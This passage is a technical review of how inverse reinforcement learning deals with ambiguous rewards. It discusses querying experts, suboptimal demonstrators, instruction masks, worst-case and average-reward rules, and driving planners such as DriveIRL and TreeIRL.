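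The guarantee is far too weak to plan with. The bound on the expected number of questions is over 100 billion for a regret below 1 with 95 per cent probability, given 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and an expert with β = 1. The rule did much better in experiments. In a grid with 100 cells and two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret within 50 questions. The unweighted version, which the proof covers, did about as well as Brown and colleagues' rule. In a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, their rule did about as well as both versions.

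Questions like these can fill gaps in the recordings, including dangerous situations that rarely occur naturally. But they only reveal more about the driver's policy in the same environment, so even perfect answers in every state would leave the shaping unresolved. The value at risk can therefore fall to zero on the original road while the learned reward is still badly wrong for a new one. Computing the value at risk with the new road's dynamics would be safer. If it stays high no matter how many questions the driver answers, the engineer needs a different kind of information.

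The goal also affects which questions are worth asking. Once it is clear that one action is better than another, PAC-EIG assigns no value to learning by how much. This is efficient if the policy will stay on the same road, but the size of the difference can matter on a new one. Bajgar and colleagues offer a second rule for learning the reward itself, which seems better when the reward has to transfer. They tested neither rule under changed dynamics.

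### Recordings from weaker drivers

Recordings of a driver who always acts optimally don't show how bad the rejected actions are. A less skilled driver takes some of those actions, so if we know roughly how good that driver is, we can put an upper limit on how bad the actions are.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, describe the feasible set of rewards for one optimal expert and any number of weaker ones. (They later published the work as *Sub-optimal Experts Mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.) The engineer must know a limit ξ on how much return each weaker expert loses. A reward remains in the feasible set only if it makes the optimal expert's policy optimal and keeps every weaker expert's loss within its limit.

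In the two-state truck scene, suppose a learner is too nervous to change lane and stays behind the truck for ever, and we know that the learner's return is within 1 of the best possible. With γ = 0.5, staying behind the truck counts as two seconds after discounting, so each second of keeping lane can be at most 0.5 worse than changing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we have only the optimal driver's recordings, the difference could be as large as 1, so adding the learner's recordings halves the range.

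A weaker driver is most informative when they behave very differently from the expert but do almost as well. One who drives exactly like the expert adds nothing, and one who might be terrible adds little, because the limit on how much worse they can be is so loose. But Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set takes at least as many samples as the original problem, and can take far more if the weaker experts behave erratically. Their paper is purely theoretical.

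Recordings of weaker drivers can't reduce the ambiguity that comes from shaping. In the formula for the feasible set, these recordings limit only the shortfalls of the actions that the expert avoids, and those limits don't involve the values, one for each state, that produce the shaping.

Often there is no optimal driver to record. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to this case. For each demonstrator, they find all the rewards under which that person's loss is within a declared limit, then keep only the rewards that qualify for every demonstrator. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but not enlarge it. They prove that the set can come close to containing only rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires the demonstrators together to cover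 enough different behaviour and the declared limits to be tight enough.

They tested this on a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They chose the reward in the set that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy. The table shows how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

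| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it fits the demonstrators' average behaviour. Nineteen out of twenty demonstrators ignore any given shortcut, so the average driver appears not to want it. The feasible-set method doesn't treat an action as bad just because most people avoid it. The same problem might arise with a fleet of ordinary drivers if each knows a few good manoeuvres.

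Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model's reward on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The learned reward preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy, which is worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would get.

In practice, the declared limits are hard to set. A fleet operator may know from accident records which drivers are better, but not how much reward each one loses, since the reward is unknown. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while with one that is too loose, that driver's recordings rule out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Even with perfect limits, their guarantee concerns the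 best policy in the original environment, so harmful shaping can remain.

### Saying what matters

A driver who overtakes a truck can simply tell the engineer that they want to get home sooner. Such an instruction rules out the left-lane reward without any further driving. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use instructions in this way to teach a robot arm how to hand over a mug of coffee. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers that describe its hand, the table, a laptop and a person. The method has four steps:

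1. Collect demonstrations, each with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", give a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The model infers what the person meant from the difference between the paths. If the arm curved around the laptop, the person probably meant the laptop.
3. Ask a language model which of the 19 numbers matter for the clarified instruction. The resulting list of relevant and irrelevant numbers is the mask.
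4. Train a neural network that takes the state and the instruction and outputs a reward. The training loss is the usual maximum entropy loss plus λ times a masking loss, where λ here sets how much the mask counts.

To compute the masking loss, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the reward changes. A reward that doesn't depend on any of the irrelevant numbers has a masking loss of zero.

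For the driver whose left lane was always the faster one, a weight of 0.5 on each feature fits the recordings exactly as well as a weight of 1 on the faster lane alone. If the mask marks lane position as irrelevant, noise between 0 and 1 in that feature changes the first reward by 0.25 on average and doesn't change the second, so training moves towards the second. Unlike a general preference for simple rewards, the mask contains new information about what this driver wants.

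Hwang and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with preferences that combined up to five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times less data than a method that gave the network the same instructions without a masking loss. They also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers. That worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from a language model, because the network could not recover a number that the model had wrongly removed.

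For vague instructions, the language model's clarifications included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. The table shows how much this improved the masks. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
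| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification mostly stopped the model from marking too much as relevant, but it also made the model miss slightly more of what was relevant. The clarifications came from GPT-5 and the masks from GPT-4o, so newer models would probably make fewer errors.

Hwang and colleagues then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, with two experts guiding it by hand. Regret on new preferences was 44.8 per cent lower with generated masks, and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect ones, than with the method without a masking loss. To calculate regret, Hwang and colleagues used the learned reward to pick the best of a set of test trajectories. They didn't train a new policy, which might have exploited errors in the reward that the test trajectories didn't expose. The task was also much simpler than driving,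 where other road users react and many more quantities might matter.

An instruction can show which features matter, but usually not how much. "Get me home quickly, but don't drive too close to anyone" doesn't specify how to trade speed against distance, and asking the person to compare a fast drive with a cautious one would be a better way to find out. Masking the irrelevant features also doesn't rule out reward shaping that depends only on the relevant ones.

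Mistakes in the mask are also most harmful where the recordings are most ambiguous. Suppose a driver likes the left lane, but the language model marks lane position as irrelevant. Recordings from roads where the left lane is always faster can't correct this mistake. A reward for speed and a reward for being in the left lane fit those recordings equally well, so even with a small λ, the mask determines which one is learned. The engineer could check by asking the driver to compare a slower drive in the left lane with a faster drive in another lane.

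## Training a policy when several rewards remain possible

An engineer may run out of demonstrations to collect, questions to ask and safe assumptions to make while several rewards still fit the data. Villin and colleagues showed that some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited demonstrations. The engineer still has to train one policy, and so needs a rule for choosing it.

### Three rules, three different policies

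The speed, distance and left-lane rewards all fit the recorded lane change. Suppose the new car is behind a truck doing 80 km/h in the right lane. The left lane has no trucks but moves at only 70 km/h. A slip road leads to the right lane of another motorway, where the car would follow a truck doing 100 km/h. Either move takes one second, during which the car receives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table shows each policy's return under each reward.

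| Policy | Speed | Distance | Left lane | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Move to the left lane | 6.3 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Take the slip road | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

The best possible return is 9 under every reward. If an engineer picks one reward arbitrarily, the car will learn to take the slip road under the speed reward, or to move to the left lane under either of the others. Maximising the average return also leads to the left lane. Minimising the largest regret keeps the car behind the truck.

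Staying isn't the best policy under any of the three rewards, so picking one reward would never lead to it. Choosing at random between the other two policies doesn't help either. The best such mixture moves to the left lane 40 per cent of the time and has a regret of 1.08 whichever reward is right.

### Measuring what the ambiguity costs

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick a reward arbitrarily and then give no estimate of how much the resulting choice might lose. They start from what the engineer wants to do with the reward. Each use has a loss L(r, x), which is what the engineer would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward. When the task is to train a policy for a new road, x is the policy and L is its regret there. Their rule is to choose the x that achieves

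min over x of max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x).

The resulting number is called the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use, and in the table it is 1.0. If the engineer can tolerate a loss of 1, the car can stay behind the truck and no more data is needed. Otherwise, the engineer needs more information about the driver or must accept a weaker guarantee.

This is less strict than the earlier test for harmless ambiguity, which requires all remaining rewards to lead to the same choice. Suppose changing lane earns 1 and staying earns 0 under one reward, while changing earns 0.99 and staying earns 1 under another. The rewards disagree about the best action, but a car that changes lane loses at most 0.01. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture of the two actions would be better still. With a gap this small it would be much worse, because it loses 0.5 under the first reward.)

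The worst-case loss also helps the engineer decide what to ask next. In the table, finding out whether the driver cares about speed would reduce the worst-case loss from 1 to 0. Finding out whether a driver who doesn't care about speed prefers distance or the left lane would not change it.

The worst-case rule can do much better than an arbitrary choice of reward. If the driver always acts optimally, the arbitrary choice could be the all-zero reward, and a car trained on it could do anything. On the original road, the worst-case rule would copy the driver and lose no reward. Some imitation methods, including Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, already amount to this rule for the original road.

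On a new road, the rule is generally hard to compute. With three candidate rewards we can check every entry in a table, but a feasible set usually contains infinitely many. Finding the worst reward for a given policy means maximising a convex function, and no efficient general method exists for doing that.

### What Rob-ReL can solve

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, therefore only estimates how much better one given policy is than another under the person's unknown reward, and doesn't train a policy.

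This problem is easier because the difference between two policies' returns is linear in the reward. The difference ranges from a minimum m to a maximum M across the feasible set. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. In the table, moving to the left lane instead of staying changes the return by −1.7 under the speed reward and by +1 under the other two. The estimate is therefore −0.35, with an error of up to 1.35.

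Rob-ReL finds the two ends as follows:

1. Estimate from recordings how often each policy takes each action in each state. Explore the environments where experts gave demonstrations, to learn their dynamics.
2. Start from a reward of zero and adjust it step by step to lower the difference between the policies. Whenever the reward contradicts something known about the person, increase the penalty for that contradiction. The average of the rewards along the way gives m.
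3. Repeat step 2 in the opposite direction to get M.
4. Return the midpoint and half the width of the range.

The information about the person can include demonstrations and comparisons of two drives or two policies. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof needs at least one reward that satisfies every constraint by some margin, so the engineer must allow for demonstrators being somewhat suboptimal.

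In a simulated example, Rob-ReL was given a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, using one demonstration and five comparisons. The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL found that the difference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02 and estimated it at 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

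The range includes zero, so six pieces of information were not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred. If the whole range had been above zero, an engineer could have chosen the first policy without knowing her reward. The most practical use of Rob-ReL for driving seems to be comparing a few policies that other methods have already trained. But the experiment had only three unknown reward values and used the exact dynamics and policies, so it provides little evidence about larger problems.

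### Averaging the remaining rewards

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue that the worst-case rule can be too conservative and propose minimising the average regret instead. The average of the best possible return does not depend on the policy, and the policy's own return is linear in the reward, so minimising average regret is the same as training a policy on the average reward, or centroid. This requires only ordinary planning.

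Choosing what to average over is difficult because the feasible set is unbounded. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but this favours some policies before the engineer has seen any recordings. Suppose a driver in state 1 can stay there or move permanently to state 2, where two actions are available. With a discount factor close to 1, staying is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in state 2. For random rewards, this happens one time in three, so leaving is twice as likely to be the best choice.

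Lazzati and Metelli limit the state values and the shortfalls of the rejected actions instead of the rewards. This gives equal weight to every policy that the driver might demonstrate, and gives the average reward, or centroid, a simple formula. For an entropy-regularised driver, Cao and colleagues write the reward as λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Under the new limits, each v(s) is spread evenly between −C and C, so it averages zero and both terms containing v disappear. Up to scale, the centroid is log π(a|s). For a driver who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the driver's action and 0 for the others in every state the driver visits. In unvisited states, it is 1/A for each of the A actions.

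The engineer can compute these rewards from recordings alone, without knowing the dynamics. If the driver always acts optimally, visits 20 states and reaches each of them in at least 5 per cent of recordings, about 120 recordings are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding the centroid exactly.

But log π(a|s) is the reward discussed earlier that can make IRL no better than behaviour cloning. In the two-state truck scene, it gives −0.47 for the driver's usual action and −0.97 for the other one, both behind the truck and on the clear road. If the truck starts moving over for cars behind it, a car trained on this reward keeps changing lane behind the truck for ever, and its true return is 0 instead of 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this result. If the driver is always optimal or Boltzmann-rational and visits every state, and there are no new constraints, the driver's usual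 action in each state remains optimal for the centroid under any dynamics and any discount factor, so training on this average reward amounts to copying the driver.

Lazzati and Metelli's experiments show the same tendency. An expert moved around a grid of 100 cells. The new environment reversed every direction, so that choosing "left" moved the agent right, and in some tests certain cells were also off limits. Policies trained on the centroids mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. They were very similar to a policy designed to match the expert's visits and actions as closely as possible. Lazzati and Metelli compared the policies visually and did not measure regret under a true reward, so the experiments don't show that the new behaviour was good.

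Planning with the centroid can still do more than behavioural cloning. If new constraints block the driver's route, planning can find a way back to familiar states, where the reward for repeating the driver's actions is higher. The method currently works only for problems small enough to list every state.

### How the choice of candidates affects the answer

The average rule depends on how the engineer counts candidates. In the opening table, the distance and left-lane rewards give identical returns. If the engineer treats them as one candidate with the same weight as speed, the average returns become 8 for staying, 7.65 for the left lane and 8.1 for the slip road. Under the rule, the engineer would now choose the slip road, despite having learned nothing new about the driver.

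Centring the state values on zero has a similar effect. In the polite-truck scene, it means assuming that the clear road is equally likely to be worth more or less than the place behind the truck. If the engineer knew that the clear road was worth between 0 and 2 more, the average difference would be 1 and the car would correctly keep its lane.

Counting a candidate twice doesn't change which policy the worst-case rule picks, but rescaling it can. Doubling the speed reward gives a candidate that fits recordings of an always-optimal driver just as well as the original. Adding it to the table raises the largest regret of staying to 2, so the rule now picks the slip road, whose largest regret is 1.8. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where rewards have no limit on scale and every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule can't choose between them. Limiting rewards to between −1 and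 1 avoids this, but they say it isn't clear what bias the limit introduces.

A stricter model of the driver also shrinks the feasible set. Assuming that the driver is exactly optimal, rather than nearly optimal, can only lower the calculated worst-case loss. But if the assumption is wrong, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the car's actual loss could exceed the calculated worst case.

Even with a well-chosen set of rewards, each rule can fail in its own way. Suppose a hundred rewards remain. Under 99 of them, overtaking is worth 1 more than staying, but under the last it is worth 50 less, perhaps because that reward heavily penalises passing close to a cyclist. Overtaking is still better by 0.49 on average, so the average rule chooses it despite the danger. Now suppose overtaking is only 2 worse under the last reward. The largest possible regret is then 2 for overtaking and 1 for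 staying, so the worst-case rule chooses staying even though overtaking is better under 99 of the 100 rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli mention a 2020 method by Brown, Niekum and Petrik that uses risk measures, which can give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. For a car, it might be simpler to rule out any policy that counts as dangerous under at least one plausible reward, then choose among the rest by averaging over the rewards.

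### Solving for the old and new environments together

Finite data cause errors even after the engineer has settled on one reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how those errors carry over to a new environment. In its example, drivers are recorded on a test track and the car must drive on city streets.

They deal with the ambiguity by convention, such as setting the reward for one action to zero in every state. Economists often do this, but the choice of convention can affect which policy is best when the dynamics change. If keeping lane always earns zero in the truck scene, the recordings imply a reward of 1 for changing lane behind the truck and −1 for changing lane on the clear road. With the polite truck, the best policy for this reward is again to change lanes behind the truck for ever. Better estimation can't fix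 this, and Hao and colleagues don't claim to resolve the ambiguity.

The usual method has two steps. The engineer estimates the reward from the old environment, then plans in the new one as if that estimate were exact. Any error left over from the first step goes straight into the second. The coupled method solves both problems at once. Let q₁ represent the reward learned from the old environment and q₂ the Q values in the new one. Let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts by which q₁ and q₂ fail to satisfy the equations for their environments. The method looks for the q₁ and q₂ that minimise, and the test functions l₁ and l₂ that maximise,

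(β/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂⟩.

The test functions are used to find places where the equations fail, and the squared terms favour small, stable solutions. The number β sets how strongly this applies to q₁.

A single equation shows why this helps. Suppose q₁ must satisfy q₁ = 0.1 + 0.9q₁, so the right answer is 1, but the solver stops at 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0.82, so the two sides differ by only 0.02. The two-step method uses 0.8 uncorrected. The coupled method in effect divides the 0.02 by 1 − 0.9 and adds the result, 0.2, which is the full error. This correction can't fix mistakes in the equation itself. If limited data lead us to estimate the 0.9 as 0.89, the corrected answer is about 0.91 instead of 1.

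In the full problem the correction is only approximate, but Hao and colleagues prove that it removes the direct, first-order effect of the leftover error. However, the method requires solving a larger problem, and its guarantee holds only if recordings from the old environment cover the states that matter in the new one. They don't claim that it performs better with every finite data set.

They tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the old one in its patient dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight. The convention fixed the reward for giving no treatment. The table shows results with 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, averaged over 10 training runs on each of 10 data sets. Value error is the mean squared error in the estimated state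 values. Lower is better for both measures.

| Entropy weight in the new environment | Value error, two-step | Value error, coupled | Regret, two-step | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method cut the value error by about 90 per cent, but cut regret by only 1 to 4 per cent. A policy depends on how the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises or lowers all their values together has little effect on the policy. Most of the two-step method's errors were evidently of this kind, because differences between the learned and optimal policies accounted for very little of the value error under either method.

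One variant started from the two-step solution and then corrected it. Its value error was about the same as the coupled method's at the lowest entropy weight, but its reward error was more than three times the two-step method's. An accurate reward for the old environment and accurate values for the new one are therefore different goals. The coupled method would be most useful to an engineer who needs to predict how well a policy will do before deploying it. In this test, it made little difference to the choice of policy.

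## Tests on driving with rewards learned from human drivers

Researchers can't check a learned reward against a human driver's true one, so they either compare the car's path with the driver's or score the car's driving in some other way. These tests give evidence about disambiguation only if they include suitable new scenes and researchers change only the rule for choosing the reward. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study came close to isolating that rule by comparing maximum entropy IRL with maximum margin planning, but it used the same road network throughout. Most later studies use maximum entropy IRL without trying another rule.

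### From a roundabout to an unseen merge

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used recordings from two American roundabouts. In 113 of them, a car crossed the roundabout without interacting with anyone else. Another 233 each show two cars, one merging and one already in the roundabout. The researchers trained on 80 of the solo drives and 150 of the pairs, and tested on the rest.

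The reward is a weighted sum of features. Four of these describe the car's own motion: how far its speed is from the limit, its forward acceleration, its sideways acceleration, and its jerk, which is how quickly the forward acceleration changes. For the pairs of cars, the reward also includes how close the two would come within the next second and the gap between the times they would reach the crossing point.

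Maximum entropy IRL needs the value of Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every trajectory the driver could have taken. A car has infinitely many possible trajectories, so engineers can only estimate Z. Wu and colleagues compared four methods that estimate it differently, first on the held-out recordings and then on merges with a different road structure. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the human's.

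| Method | How it estimates Z | Free driving, same roundabout | Free driving, new merge | Pairs, same roundabout | Pairs, new merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' | Samples of feasible, collision-free paths | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Opt-IRL | The single best path | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| CIOC | The shape of the reward close to the human's path | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
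| Guided cost learning | Samples from a policy that it trains | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

All four methods use the maximum entropy principle, so the large gap between 0.74 and 46.70 metres isn't evidence about that principle. Guided cost learning differs from the others in several ways. Its reward is a neural network that takes the raw trajectory as input, with no hand-made features. It also trains a second network to drive, whereas the other methods use a model of the car's motion, so some of the error may come from the policy and not from the reward.

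Restricting the reward to a few physical quantities is one way to reduce ambiguity, and it may explain part of the gap. But guided cost learning's error was already 18 times as large on the roundabout where it trained, where ambiguity does no harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small for a neural network. If a method can't predict free driving on the first road, its failure on the second is weak evidence about the effect of ambiguity.

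The other three methods use the same features and the same kind of reward. Their errors in free driving all rose to three to four times the original, but their errors for pairs hardly rose.

The way a method estimates Z can also distort the reward. Suppose a driver brakes gently half the time and hard half the time, and so is indifferent between the two. If the sampler produces nine hard-braking paths for every gentle one, the model can match the driver only by giving gentle braking a reward about 2.2 (log 9) higher than hard braking, a preference the driver does not have.

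Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the samples into bins by their features and evening out the number in each bin. This is the only step they varied on its own. It cut the error in free driving from 0.26 to 0.21 metres, but for pairs the error was slightly higher with the step (0.072 metres) than without it (0.067). They ran this comparison only at the original roundabouts, so it doesn't show whether the step helps a reward to transfer.

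Wu and colleagues also penalised the absolute size of the weights, which helps to choose among weights that fit about equally well, but they didn't report results without the penalty. With the weight on forward acceleration fixed at 1, the weight on jerk was 0.363 in free driving and 0.007 for interacting pairs. They conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. Another possible explanation is that acceleration and jerk tend to rise and fall together, so weight could shift between them with little effect on the fit. They also scaled each feature by its largest value in the data, which makes weights from different data sets hard to compare.

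### Separate rewards for straights and bends

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) used IRL to replace manual tuning of a planner in a Volkswagen prototype. At each planning step, the planner generates about 4,000 possible manoeuvres and chooses the one with the highest reward, subject to some fixed constraints. The reward is a weighted sum of 12 features, including acceleration, jerk and distance from the lane's centre and the kerb. The researchers used the manoeuvres closest to a human's recorded path as demonstrations and adjusted the weights to make those manoeuvres more likely.

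They write that maximum entropy "solves the ambiguity of imperfect demonstrations" by recovering a distribution over reward functions. But as with the textbook account discussed earlier, their formula gives a distribution over behaviour, in this case manoeuvres.

Rosbach and colleagues learned one reward for straight roads and another for bends, then tested them on separate stretches of road. When learning started from random weights, the average distance between the chosen manoeuvre and the human's path fell by 73 per cent on the straight and 43 per cent on the bends. When it started from weights that an expert had tuned by hand, the distance fell by 22 per cent on the straight and 4 per cent on the bends. The learned weights therefore matched the human's path at least as closely as the expert's weights did on the bends, and much more closely on the straight.

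The test was also easy in other ways. The researchers switched off the detection of other road users, and after every planning step they put the simulated car back on the human's path, so its errors could not build up. They never varied the rule for choosing the reward. An expert set the discount factor by hand, and an error in that factor would be hard to see on roads like those in the training data, because the weights can partly compensate for it there.

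A follow-up by the same group, *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), gives the reason for having separate rewards. A single set of weights didn't carry over well between situations, since keeping to the lane's centre matters more on a straight than on a bend. The follow-up compared four ways of handling this, using 15 features and recordings from three drives around a route in central Hamburg:

- **One set of weights** for all situations.
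- **One set per situation**, with the researchers labelling the situations in advance.
- **Clusters**, where the algorithm sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns weights for each group.
- **A neural network** that looks at all the planner's current options and produces new weights for the next planning step.

On the training data, the expected distance from the human's path fell by 60 per cent with one set of weights, 74 per cent with clusters and 78 per cent with the network. The test used other segments of the same route. In sharp curves, and in stops and turns at traffic lights, the network's average distance was 21 per cent lower than the clusters'. Where the car only had to stop and start, the network's distance was 13 per cent lower than with weights learned for that situation. In plain lane following, the network did worse than both alternatives, and its weights varied a lot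 from one planning step to the next, although the situation was simple.

A closer fit doesn't necessarily make the learned reward less ambiguous. People presumably don't change what they want from driving at every bend. If the weights have to change, the features probably leave out something the driver cares about, or the weights also encode facts about the road. Letting the weights change at each step also gives the learner more ways to explain the same recording, whereas Shehab and colleagues allow as few changes as possible. The Hamburg test can't show how much this harms generalisation to new kinds of situation, because the test segments contained the same four kinds as the training segments.

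### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, which they call the first planner based on IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. They work at Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars. The planner has three stages:

1. **Generate.** A hand-written program produces 50 to 150 paths along the route, with accelerations from a hard brake to a moderate speeding up.
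2. **Check.** A safety filter imagines that the car follows a path for one second and then brakes firmly, while all the other vehicles brake hard. It removes the path if the car would come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.
3. **Score.** A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

Only the third stage is learned. The network has about 88,700 parameters and uses six groups of features, including time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead, jerk and how well the path keeps to the speed limit. The data come from about 556 hours of driving by skilled drivers in central Las Vegas, split 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. The researchers removed every scene with a lane change because they wanted the car to learn to follow traffic smoothly.

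Phan-Minh and colleagues say that maximum entropy IRL avoids the ambiguities of matching feature totals. In their method, a path's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all generated paths, and training raises the probability of the path closest to the human's. Apart from one adjustment, the loss is the same as in behaviour cloning with whole paths as the actions. The method does not separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later.

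In the motorway scene, if each path lasted one second, the network would score changing lane one point higher than staying, purely because the road beyond is faster. This score would not transfer to a car towing a caravan, because staying is then the better choice but the score for the first second is still higher for changing. DriveIRL's paths last several seconds, so its scores cover more of what follows, but they still mix in whatever comes after the path ends.

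The adjustment, called focal loss, multiplies the loss for each example by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the network gives to the demonstrated path, so training concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. It also shrinks the differences between scores. For a driver who changes lane 73 times in 100, the loss is smallest when the network predicts 59 per cent, which makes the difference between the two paths' scores 0.37 instead of 1. The car's choice stays the same, because it always takes the path with the highest score. But an engineer who used these scores to train a new policy would be understating the driver's preference for changing lane.

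The researchers tested the planner in closed loop on 3,000 held-out ten-second scenes, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1 except the distance from the human's path, which also includes a penalty for heading errors.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from human | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 | 0.001 |
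| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 | 0.003 |
| IDM (a rule for following the car ahead) | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 | 0.005 |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 | 0.161 |

DriveIRL drives much more like a person than IDM does. The differences in collisions are small, since rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 mean about 3, 9 and 15 collisions in 3,000 scenes. The comparison doesn't include a cloned policy, so it can't show whether learning a score was better than copying the driver directly. The test scenes were new, but they came from the same part of the same city as the training scenes.

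Using 1,000 scenes, Phan-Minh and colleagues changed many parts of the system one at a time, but they did not vary the rule for choosing the reward. Removing the time-to-collision feature raised the collision rate from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. Training without random shifts in the car's starting position lowered the safety score from 0.925 to 0.850.

The change closest to a test of disambiguation was to the demonstrations. DriveIRL normally treats the generated path nearest to the human's as the correct answer. When the researchers used the human's actual path instead, comfort fell from 0.840 to 0.553. They attribute the drop to recorded and generated paths coming from different distributions. A network can probably learn to recognise a recorded path by small irregularities, so a reward for looking like a recording would fit the training data very well. But that reward cannot help choose a path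 on the road, where every option is generated. Using the nearest generated path as the correct answer rules this reward out.

One of the features may cause a similar problem. It gives the network the last second of the car's motion along with each proposed path. This helps the car drive smoothly, and removing the feature lowered comfort from 0.840 to 0.697, but it also allows the network to reward the car for continuing whatever it was already doing. We saw earlier that adding the last action to the state can bring back much of the shaping ambiguity.

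On the Strip, the car drove autonomously for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter and for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. Most of the remaining miles were in places where the safety driver had to take over anyway, such as construction zones and bus stops. Apart from these takeovers, the safety driver intervened for undesired behaviour twice without the filter and never with it. The drives show that a learned score can work in real traffic, but they were too short to measure safety and took place in the same district where the training data was collected.

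### Better candidate paths

Motional's later system keeps the learned scorer but generates the candidate paths differently. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *TreeIRL* that the safety driver had to take over from DriveIRL multiple times. They found that most of the paths DriveIRL generated sped up or slowed down too much for the situation. Sometimes every path was unsuitable, so even an accurate reward could not have selected a good one.

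TreeIRL generates paths with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and focuses on the promising ones. The search is mainly used to find safe paths that make progress, and the scorer picks the most human-like of these. The researchers trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of human driving and tested the system in large-scale simulations and on more than 500 miles of road around Las Vegas. They report that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving among the planners they compared.

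They also changed how training selects the path closest to the human's. Errors in speed now count five times as much, and errors far in the future count less, partly because recordings contain events nobody could have foreseen. If a driver waits at a red light that turns green three seconds later, the recorded path shows the car moving off, and a scorer whose input shows only the red light learns to reward moving off. This is another wrong reward that fits the recordings, and giving distant points less weight makes the scorer less likely to learn it.

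TreeIRL and DriveIRL therefore both use the maximum entropy loss but differ in their candidate paths and training targets, so any improvement could come from either change. As the braking example showed, the set of candidate paths also affects what the scorer learns, so the two systems learn different rewards.

### Rewards fitted to rules

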